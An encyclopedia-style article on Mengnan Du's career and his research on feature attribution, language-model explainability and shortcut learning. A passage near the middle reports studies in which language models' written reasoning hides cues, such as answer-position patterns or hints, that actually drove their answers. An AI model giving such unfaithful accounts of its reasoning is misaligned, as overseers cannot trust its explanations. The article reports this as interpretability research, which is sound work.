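# Mengnan Du: career and research in interpretable machine learning

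## Career at Texas A&M, NJIT and Shenzhen

Mengnan Du is a computer scientist who works on interpretable machine learning, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. He earned his doctorate at Texas A&M University and then spent about three years on the faculty of the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). In June 2026, his homepage listed him as an assistant professor in the School of Artificial Intelligence at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen). Most of his recent papers are about large language models (LLMs), networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

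A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, and there are often billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can print these numbers, but they have no labels, and the output comes with no explanation. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stopped fire engine. The people in the car cannot tell why, and at motorway speed the mistake could cause a crash. They argue that such worries have held back the use of complex models in fields where a wrong decision does serious harm.

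### Terms

Interpretability is the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms people can understand. Du and his co-authors use "explainability" for the same thing.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. For the car, it would pick out the parts of that camera image that pushed the network towards driving on. A global explanation describes how the model works overall, for instance what its internal units respond to across all images. According to Du and colleagues, local explanations help users decide whether to trust a prediction, while global explanations help them decide whether to trust the model.

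Permutation feature importance is a simple global method from their survey. The analyst records a trained model's average score on a test set, then shuffles one input feature across the set and scores the model again. If the feature is income, for example, each loan applicant's income moves to another applicant's record. After repeating this for every feature, the analyst ranks the features by how far the score fell. The method works for nearly any model with hand-made input features because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. A bank could use it to learn that its model relies heavily on income, but explaining why a particular applicant was refused requires a local method.

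Permutation importance is also a post-hoc explanation, which means the analyst produces it for an existing model without changing it. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start, such as a small decision tree. Du and his co-authors describe a trade-off: a readable model gives an exact explanation but may make worse predictions, while a post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce the model's accuracy but is only an approximation.

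Because it is an approximation, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction, and a convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. Reading the explanation more closely will not settle the matter, so researchers interfere with something and watch the output. Xia Hu, Du's doctoral supervisor, showed one such test in a February 2020 tutorial at Texas A&M, whose slides TAMIDS (2020), the university's data science institute, published. It works by ablation: alter the input in the light of the explanation, run the model again, and see how far the prediction for the label in question moves. If the explanation is faithful, it should hardly move. (This makes sense where the alteration takes away only what the explanation treats as unimportant.)

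Yu-Neng Chuang and ten co-authors, including Du and Hu, later built FaithLM to test the explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. Its abstract, on the ACL Anthology's author page *Mengnan Du*, defines an explanation as faithful if contradicting it shifts the prediction. Suppose a model answers a question and cites a certain fact as its reason. If a hint denying that fact leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on it.

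### Texas A&M

Du studied in Hu's research group, the Data Analytics at Texas A&M (DATA) Lab. He was there by 2018, when he, Ninghao Liu and Hu, all in the university's computer science department, wrote their survey. *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, highlighted it on the cover of its January 2020 issue. This was unusual exposure for a doctoral student's paper, since the magazine's readers come from every branch of computing.

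Du did technical work alongside the survey. Hu's 2020 slides cite a paper Du presented in 2019 on attributing the predictions of recurrent neural networks to the words in their input. Also in 2019, the organisers of the conferences WWW (the web), ICDM (data mining) and INFORMS (operations research) selected papers by Du as best-paper winners or candidates.

Du had his doctorate by the summer of 2022, when the Institute for Data Science's newsletter *VOL 2 ISSUE 4* (2022) introduced him to NJIT. He had also been a research intern at Microsoft Research and Adobe Research and a software engineering intern at Intel, and had spent time at Baidu Research and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com. The newsletter credits him with more than 40 papers, over 1,800 citations and an h-index of 15, meaning 15 of his papers had at least 15 citations each.

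### NJIT

NJIT (2022) announced Du as one of six new assistant professors in its Ying Wu College of Computing for 2022–2023. He joined the Data Science department. Asked about his goals for the first year, Du replied, "I expect to develop an externally funded research team of national prominence." The first outside funding on that scale came in August 2023, near the end of his first year, from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science.

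The grant funds work on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unreliable on other data. NJIT's project record, *Collaborative Research*, lists the grant as $400,000, running from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027. The plan treats shortcuts mainly as a data problem. The researchers look for them in single examples, input features and whole tasks, then try to remove them by adding to the training data or by penalising the network during training for relying on them. The plan ends with a trial in two medical informatics systems. Medicine is a demanding test because a model trained on one hospital's records may have learned that hospital's practices along with the signs of disease.

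Du is the award's principal investigator at NJIT. The NSF calls a project "collaborative" when several institutions hold linked awards. Na Zou, another of Du's co-authors, lists the same project on Zou's *Research* page. The award runs for well over a year after Du's departure from NJIT.

The university gave Du smaller sums through faculty seed grants in April 2023 and April 2024. In May 2024 the college gave him its Outstanding Achievement in Research Award, and in June he received a Cisco Research Award. He has since written papers with researchers at Cisco. Ali Payani of Cisco Research worked with him on a 2025 survey of how models that handle both images and text match the two, and on a 2026 paper about describing a model's internal states in words.

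Du's research shifted towards explaining language models during these years. On arrival he described his work as the intersection of trustworthy machine learning and natural language understanding, with a further interest in explainable, fair and robust networks. *Machine, Deep and Reinforcement Learning*, NJIT's guide to its research, also lists explainability, fairness and robustness, and adds the trustworthiness of language models. In 2026 his homepage describes a research programme centred on language models, with explaining them as the main topic. Two papers that journals accepted in 2023 reflect the shift. One is about shortcut learning in language models, and the other surveys methods for explaining them.

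### The move to Shenzhen

Du probably moved from NJIT to CUHK-Shenzhen in autumn 2025, and by February 2026 at the latest. He still gave NJIT as his affiliation on a paper dated September 2025. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on describing the internal features of language models, lists him at CUHK-Shenzhen. It first appeared in November 2025, but the Shenzhen address may date from a later revision. The version with that address was in circulation by February 2026.

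In Shenzhen, Du leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Research (TMLR) Lab. By November 2025 he was also an action editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, also abbreviated TMLR. An action editor finds reviewers for a submission and makes the decision on it. Earlier that year, Du accepted an invitation to become an associate editor of *Applied AI Letters*.

Much of the field's work appears at conferences, where area chairs use reviewers' reports to recommend which papers to accept, and senior area chairs oversee the area chairs. Du has been an area chair for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AISTATS, and for ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. He was invited to be a senior area chair for EMNLP, the other large conference on language processing, in 2025 and 2026. He also helped organise a workshop on explaining language models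 at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and is to co-chair the doctoral consortium, a session for PhD students, at the data mining conference WSDM in 2027.

Du's research now extends beyond interpretability. His homepage lists law, finance and bioinformatics as fields where he wants to apply language models. ACL accepted six of his papers in 2026. The four in the main proceedings were a survey of LLM agents for legal work, two financial benchmarks and a new design for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The other two used sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal states into readable features, and appeared in *Findings*, the conference's second-tier volume.

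Some of Du's applied work returns to earlier themes. For the benchmark FinCall-Surprise, Dong Shu, Du and two colleagues collected 2,688 conference calls between companies and analysts from 2019 to 2021, with transcripts, audio and slides. They tested 26 models on predicting whether earnings would depart from expectations. Many models had high accuracy, but this often meant little, because the outcomes were so unevenly distributed that a model could score well by always predicting the most common one. The NSF project also addresses models that get good scores for bad reasons.

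ContractEval, a 2025 benchmark from Shuang Liu, Du and three others, compared 4 proprietary and 15 open-source models at finding risky clauses in commercial contracts. The proprietary models did better. Turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning mode made its answers correct less often, and the researchers suggest it may have overcomplicated the simpler tasks. The ranking covers only models available in 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

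### Collaborators

Hu is Du's longest-standing collaborator. They began working together during Du's doctorate and were still publishing joint papers in 2026, when FaithLM came out. They also wrote a 2025 survey of fairness in medical machine learning with Zou and Qizhang Feng. Liu, second author of the 2018 survey, was in Du's department at Texas A&M and still publishes with Du.

Fan Yang co-wrote FaithLM with Du, as well as a study, listed by NJIT's research portal, of the layers at which language models acquire different concepts. Yang and Xuansheng Wu also worked with Du, Liu and first author Haiyan Zhao on a 2026 paper about steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its internal states while it runs. The team used a sparse autoencoder to remove noise from these vectors, which raised the success rate of steering by 4 to 16 per cent across six concepts.

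Du has continued to work with Zhao, who is at NJIT, since leaving the university. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) lists NJIT addresses for part of the team and a Shenzhen address for Du, the corresponding author. This is the paper with Payani on putting internal states into words, and EMNLP accepted it for 2026. Another of Zhao's papers with Du examined how language models represent languages other than English. It found that simple classifiers recovered linguistic structure from the models' internal states less accurately for languages with little training text.

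Shu's papers with Du range more widely. They include the two financial benchmarks, the survey of image-and-text models and a survey of sparse autoencoders. Another, published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2025, is about aligning language models with networks that process the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Shu and Du also wrote a short paper by themselves that compares ways to choose the worked examples in a prompt.

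## Explaining individual predictions

Du proposed new feature attribution methods in two of his doctoral papers. Feature attribution, the usual form of local explanation, scores each part of a single input, such as a word, for its contribution to a trained model's prediction. If a model has classified a film review as positive, for example, "refreshing" might score +0.5 and "ridiculous" −0.2.

Du returned to the subject as the last-named author on *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey that sorts attribution methods into four families by how they compute their scores.

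### Four families of methods

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest deletes one word at a time and scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls. This ignores interactions between words, and the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. Zhao and colleagues cite a question-answering model that became more confident in its answer after researchers cut the question down to nonsense. Replacing a feature instead of deleting it can add misleading evidence. In their 2018 survey, Du and colleagues warned that covering part of a photograph with a green patch may support a prediction of "grass".

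Gradient methods use the derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output f changes when input xⱼ changes slightly. They take little compute, but they can miss an input that has already had its full effect. For example, if a model's output equals its only input x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. The method therefore assigns x no importance, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

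Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, deals with this by choosing a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and adding up the gradients on the straight line from x′ to x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + a(x − x′)) da

The invented model's input scores 1 with a baseline of 0, because the output rises by 1 between baseline and input, and scores 0 with a baseline of 1, because the output is the same at both. Both scores are correct, but they reflect different comparisons, so the user has to know what the input is being compared with. Text has no obvious neutral input to serve as a baseline. Researchers have used zeros, noise and synthetic references, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the criteria for choosing remain unclear.

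Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the complex one. LIME makes many variations of the input, runs the complex model on them, fits a linear model to the results and uses its weights as the scores. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, treating them as players in a cooperative game. Each feature's score is the average change in the prediction when it joins a group of the others. The number of possible groups doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP programs estimate this average. They also need a value to replace each absent feature, so they too require a choice of baseline.

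Decomposition methods split the output into parts that add up to the whole. Some work backwards through the network one layer at a time, while Du's 2019 method goes directly from the output to the input words.

### Recurrent networks

In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented REAT, a method for explaining the predictions of recurrent neural networks. These networks read a text one word at a time and update a memory, a list of numbers, after each word. After the last word, the network multiplies the memory by a set of weights for each class to get that class's logit, a score it then converts into a probability.

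An obvious way to share out the logit is to credit each word with the change in memory when the network read it. But recurrent networks also forget. The paper's general rule for the memory hₜ after word t is

hₜ = αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + new evidence from word t

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and αₜ holds the fraction of each entry that the network keeps. The new evidence is therefore hₜ − αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁, and every later step shrinks it again. For a text of n words and a class with weights w, this gives

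score of word t = w · [(hₜ − αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ αₜ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ αₙ]

Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the weight is 1 and the text has two words. Word 1 sets the memory to 0.8. At step 2 the network keeps half of that, 0.4, and ends at −0.2, so word 1 contributes 0.4 and word 2 contributes −0.6. The obvious method, which scores each word by the change in memory, would give 0.8 and −1.0. Those scores also add up to −0.2, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

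REAT's 0.4 is word 1's share of the final number. Removing word 1 could change that number by a different amount, because how much the network kept at step 2, and what it added, depended partly on the memory word 1 had left.

The paper also gives a formula for phrases. Its intermediate terms cancel, so a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, each of which already reflects the words before it. A single run of the network produces all the scores. The rule holds exactly for the GRU, a common network design, but Du and colleagues had to approximate it for the LSTM, another common design.

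To test faithfulness, they took 142 film-review texts with two halves joined by "but", deleted the half with the higher score, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. A larger average fall means the method had found the half that mattered more to the prediction.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Two-directional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Memory change only | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
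| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Plain gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

REAT came first on all three networks, but its lead of 0.01 on the GRU is too small to mean much with 142 texts and two halves to choose from. The test also doesn't evaluate the scores of single words. Du and colleagues had found that deleting even an irrelevant word could disrupt the prediction by breaking the grammar.

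Their other test compared the scores with human judgement. In 177 texts containing both a positive and a negative adjective, they checked whether the positive one had the higher score for positive sentiment. REAT was best or joint best in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, on the two-directional GRU, the memory-change method scored 92.3 per cent to REAT's 88.5, although it had done much worse than REAT on faithfulness for the same kind of network.

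The paper's best evidence is a debugging case. An LSTM classified a review that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97 per cent confidence. REAT attributed the prediction mostly to "terribly". Du and colleagues suspected that the network treated the word like "terrible". When they replaced it with "very", the prediction became 99.53 per cent positive. Replacing "extremely" with "terribly" in two favourable reviews turned both predictions negative, which confirmed their suspicion.

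### Images, and the 2018 classification

A year earlier, Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, had worked on image classifiers. Their method looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that blends the image x with a blurred copy p:

blended image = x ⊙ m + p ⊙ (1 − m)

An optimiser adjusts the mask to keep as little of the blended image sharp as possible while producing nearly the same activations as the original at a late layer. The sharp areas show what information that layer has kept. The optimiser then adjusts the mask for one class, raising that class's probability in the blended image and lowering it in an image that shows only what the mask had hidden. Du and colleagues built the mask by weighting the network's internal feature maps. For the network they used most, this meant adjusting 512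 weights instead of about 50,000 pixels, which made speckled masks that exploit quirks of the network less likely.

On the ImageNet photo collection, the region the mask picked out did not match the object's hand-drawn box for 38.2 per cent of images. The error rate was 36.9 per cent for the best competing method, which needed a separately trained network, and 41.7 to 57.8 per cent for five others. In a test of whether the map's strongest point fell on the right object, the mask-based method scored 0.547, compared with 0.550 for the established Grad-CAM method and 0.483 for always choosing the centre.

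A map scores well on these tests if it marks the object, whatever the network relied on. If a network recognised skis by the snow around them, a faithful map would mark the snow and fail. The same doubt applies to a demonstration in which Du and colleagues altered a photo of a truck so that the network output "container ship". When they used the method to look for evidence of a truck, it still found it, which they took as a sign of robustness, but that map doesn't explain why the network output "container ship".

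The survey that became the *Communications of the ACM* article places both papers in a wider classification. Besides distinguishing local from global explanations and readable models from post-hoc explanation, Du and colleagues separate methods that work on any model from those that use the internals of one type. For neural networks, methods that use the internals pass gradients back to the input, learn a mask, or, like Du's two methods, examine the intermediate layers. The argument for using these layers is that they keep an explanation close to the network's normal operation, whereas a method that only alters inputs may provoke abnormal behaviour.

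The article also criticises the format, because a full list of scores suits developers but would overwhelm a rejected mortgage applicant. The applicant wants to know why a neighbour's application succeeded, or which two or three things to change.

### From attribution to written reasoning

By 2023 most of the interest had moved to large language models, and Zhao and colleagues divide their survey by how people use them. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers take a pre-trained model such as BERT, usually with up to a billion parameters (the values learned in training), and train it further on labelled examples of one task. In the prompting paradigm, a user describes the task in words to a much larger model. Some prompted models have had only general training on text, while others, the assistants, have also been trained on instructions and human feedback.

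Attribution suits fine-tuned models, which typically output one label. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is poorly suited to prompted models for three reasons. Prompted models reason their way to an answer, so users learn less from the scores for one example. The computation also becomes infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters, and a simple surrogate model can't capture such intricate behaviour.

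Their description of the models dates from 2023, when GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 were the leading examples, but part of their judgement still holds. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by network architecture instead, but its table still pairs LIME and a version of SHAP with BERT, and lists only prompt-based methods for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

It now seems too strong to say that scores for single examples mean little. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces the prompt's influence through each generated step to the answer. On two sets of questions, the method beat direct attribution in all 40 faithfulness comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these results leave unanswered the objection about the computation needed at the largest scale.

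### Plausibility and faithfulness

The survey's most lasting contribution is probably its argument that explanations should be judged separately for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and researchers measure it by comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators chose. A plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's reasoning. In an example from the 2018 survey, an explanation gives marital status as the reason for refusing a mortgage. The explanation may be poor, or it may accurately describe a poor model.

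Zhao and colleagues describe two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the explanation's top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. If a prediction of 0.9 drops to 0.3 without the words and to 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1, both good results. But the explanation that ranks best on one metric can rank worst on another.

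Later work has found more problems with faithfulness tests. Some tests keep each word to a degree that depends on its score. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method can then do better merely because more of the text is kept, and the paper's proposed correction makes every method keep the same expected amount. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which also measures plausibility and faithfulness separately, points to another limit. Removing the right source sentence may change little, because a language model can write plausible text from what it learned in training.

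Zhao and colleagues considered chain-of-thought explanations more suitable for prompted models, but also cited evidence against trusting them. In these explanations, a model writes out its reasoning on the way to its answer. Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The pattern influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their reasoning did not mention it. Lanham and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on some tasks, and smaller models tended to be more faithful than larger ones. In another study, people who read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often wrongly predicted how the model would answer a related question.

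Later evidence has supported this warning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the behavioural evidence of unfaithfulness as "extensive" and cites a 2025 finding that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Such reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the researchers tested only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

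*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's written reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the model can bypass them. Work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. On other questions, the answer may be fixed long before the model stops writing. Model size alone therefore seems a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the reasoning.

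### The survey's open problems

Zhao and colleagues begin their closing section with the lack of ground truth for explanations. Nobody knows the true reasons for a large model's output, so it is hard to design explanation methods, test them or choose between them. They suggest human evaluation and artificial datasets with known answers.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used artificial pairs of texts that differed by a known piece of sentiment, and applied attribution to the internal features a sparse autoencoder had identified. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at finding sentiment they had inserted, but only 0.520 at finding where they had deleted it.

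Other problems on the 2023 list concern the models more than the explanations. Zhao and colleagues ask where new abilities come from as models grow, whether fine-tuned and prompted models use different evidence for the same task, and why both take shortcuts. They note that many attention heads, the components that move information between words, seem redundant. They also want researchers to study models during training, since explaining a finished model may not show how an ability formed. For safety, they recommend including explanation tools in audits, because human feedback may become too weak to govern larger systems. In 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models* still described the field as being in its "early stages".

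### The case against attribution

The main objection to attribution is that its methods disagree and users have no good way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. When the researchers showed conflicting pairs to 24 data scientists, in 86 per cent of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

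Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong, as the two baselines for Integrated Gradients showed. The deeper problem is that people take the scores to show what the model would do if the input changed, which the methods don't address. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which had counted in their favour.

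For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem shows that two models can have identical scores and behave in opposite ways near the input. A user who sees only the scores may do no better than guess whether a higher income would help a loan application. In the invented model from earlier, the input scores 1 with a baseline of 0, yet a small change to the input from 2 doesn't affect the output. The plain gradient, which is zero, correctly reflects this. The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't cover REAT because REAT has no baseline, but REAT's scores don't predict the effect of a change either.

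Bilodeau and colleagues address the problem by first choosing a specific question, then running the model many times on inputs altered to answer it. Du's substitutions for "terribly" were a small version of this. This method takes more computation and answers only one question at a time, but the answer comes from the model's behaviour.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more convenient remedy, training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Users then don't face conflicting explanations, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the effects of intervening on the model, and concluded that agreement between methods cannot replace such causal checks.

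A more radical reply is to give up on explaining models after the fact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input and a stated margin of error. The scores must predict how those changes affect the model's output, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained on. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and ordinary perturbation fails the second. The paper proposes including masked text in training, so that masking a word later is a fair test. Because this requires changing how a model is trained, it doesn't help explain models that already exist.

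## Detecting shortcuts and unfair predictions

Du's NSF grant is on shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that stops working outside the training data. The usual example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and they often added a word such as "not" to produce a contradiction. A model can therefore score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds "not". But it will then give that answer for the premise "The shop is closed" and the hypothesis "The shop is not open", when the correct answer is entailment.

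Shortcuts are harder to detect than ordinary errors because they mostly produce right answers. Normal test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cue, so a model that relies on the cue still scores well. Testing on out-of-distribution data, in which the cue no longer goes with the answer, can reveal the shortcut. A shortcut causes unfairness when the cue is tied to a group, as a postcode can be tied to race in a mortgage decision. Unfairness can also arise without a shortcut, for instance when a model is less accurate for a group because the training data contain few of its members.

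*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small network trained on both the premise and the hypothesis reached 89.4 per cent accuracy. A network of the same design trained on the hypothesis alone reached 61.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. This shows that the data contain strong shortcuts, but not that the network trained on both sentences used them.

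### Finding shortcuts with attribution

To find out what a model uses, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared its attribution scores with statistics of its training data. They first measured how strongly the data link each word w to each label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

The logarithm reflects how much more common the label is when the word is present, and p(w, y) weights this by how often the two occur together. If there are three equally common labels, a word with p(w, y) = 0.006 that appears with "contradiction" 60 per cent of the time scores about 0.0035. A rare word with p(w, y) = 0.00001 that always appears with "contradiction" scores only about 0.00001. Common words that lean slightly towards one label therefore rank highest, and in practice these are mostly negations, numbers,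 punctuation and words like "is". Du and colleagues called the top 5 per cent of words for each label the head of the distribution.

They then trained BERT on MNLI, an inference dataset, and on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They used Integrated Gradients to score the words in the training examples. On MNLI, the highest-scoring word was a head word in 25.3 per cent of examples, and at least one of the top three was a head word in 66 per cent. The figures for FEVER were 10.8 and 31.4 per cent. Du and colleagues concluded that models strongly favour frequent cues. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because head words make up far more than 5 per cent of ordinary text, so a randomly chosen word would often be one of them.

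A more telling result is that the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 94.6 per cent of MNLI's contradictions and 96.3 per cent of its neutral pairs, although the right answer depends on both sentences. However, Du and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients only to the layers they had added on top of BERT. By that stage, BERT has already mixed information from both sentences into its numbers for each word, so a high score for a hypothesis word may partly reflect the premise.

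The paper's shortcut score for a training example has two parts:

- The first part is 1 if either of the two highest-scoring words is in the head, and 0 otherwise.
- The second part compares the model after one pass through the training data with the finished model. It is 0 if their answers differ. If they agree, it is the cosine similarity of their attribution scores, which is close to 1 when both models rely on the same words.

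The score is the sum of the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues tested whether models learn shortcuts first by splitting MNLI into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half and training on the high-scoring half before the other. Validation accuracy rose during the high-scoring half and fell once training moved to the low-scoring half. The test is partly circular, since examples whose answers settle early get higher scores by definition.

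### Training against shortcuts

Du and colleagues had noticed that models are overconfident when an example contains a strong shortcut. Their training method, LTGR, therefore lowers the confidence of the first model's predictions before using them to train a second copy. If the first model gives label j the probability pⱼ and the example's shortcut score is b, the new target is

sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b)

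The probabilities stay the same when b = 0 and become equal for all labels when b = 1. When b = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The second copy learns from these adjusted probabilities (80 per cent weight) and the correct labels (20 per cent), and the first model is no longer needed.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. MNLI and FEVER are the ordinary tests, and the others are out-of-distribution. MNLI-hard leaves out examples that a model can solve from the hypothesis alone. HANS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words, and guessing scores 50 per cent. In the Symmetric sets, the cue words appear equally often with "supports" and "refutes". Product of experts, a competing method, first trains a model on the shortcut alone so that the main model learns what the first one misses.

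| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 | 85.46 | 57.88 | 65.03 |
| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 | 82.35 | 58.09 | 64.27 |

LTGR does not reduce accuracy on the ordinary tests, whereas product of experts loses 2 to 3 points there for about the same out-of-distribution gains.

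The shortcut scores explain only part of the improvement. When Du and colleagues shuffled them among the examples, accuracy on HANS still rose by more than half of the full gain, to 55.28 per cent. Lower confidence seems to help on HANS even when the method picks the wrong examples. The scores did matter on MNLI-hard, where shuffling them reduced accuracy to 73.66 per cent, below ordinary training.

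A planted shortcut was harder to remove. Du and colleagues added an unusual quotation mark to 10 per cent of the entailment examples in the training data, then tested the model on examples that all had the mark. After ordinary training, the model answered "entailment" every time. LTGR raised accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 30.45 per cent and on neutral pairs from 0 to 17.53 per cent, so the mark still determined most answers.

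With any of these methods, a model deprived of one shortcut may use another. Du, He and colleagues acknowledge this in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey later published in *Communications of the ACM*, and suggest that it may explain why the methods help so little. None of the methods they reviewed had brought the standard BERT model to 70 per cent on HANS. Later methods search more widely. *MiMu* (2025) targets several shortcuts at once. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose patterns that are common in the training texts but not logically necessary for the task, each with a short program that checks for it.

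### Is training on data enough?

The *Communications* article also argues more broadly that training on data alone is insufficient for high-level language understanding. Datasets contain misleading cues in their words, in the overlap between sentences, in the position of answers and in writing style, and training favours the simplest features that work. Du and colleagues cite as evidence models pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. These models still did well on standard tests, so the tests evidently required little grammar. The article recommends building human knowledge into the design, training and evaluation of models.

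Some of the article's evidence counts against its argument. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with improved pre-training, scored about 20 points higher than BERT on HANS, a much larger gain than LTGR's. Larger versions of the same model also did better on unfamiliar data. GPT-3's accuracy dropped less than BERT's and RoBERTa's between ordinary and out-of-distribution tests, although it still did much better on HANS examples where the shortcut gave the right answer. These improvements came from more or better training on data, with no added human knowledge.

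Larger models can still learn shortcuts, though. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. When they put facts of one type into the pattern of another, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the 13-billion-parameter model. They also describe a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?"

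That experiment built the shortcut into the training data. The effect varied among models without this extra training. On reworded inference prompts, switching to another subject's pattern reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 from 0.61 to 0.46, but the much larger Llama-4-Maverick dropped only from 0.84 to 0.81.

Unbalanced data don't always produce a shortcut either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could search the web or run code. Some of the factual training questions contained a search-related marker. When the marker later appeared in maths problems, needless searches rose by as much as 39.2 points. A code-related marker in the maths training had almost no such effect on factual questions, although the imbalance was identical. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, which may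 be why it learned only the first shortcut.

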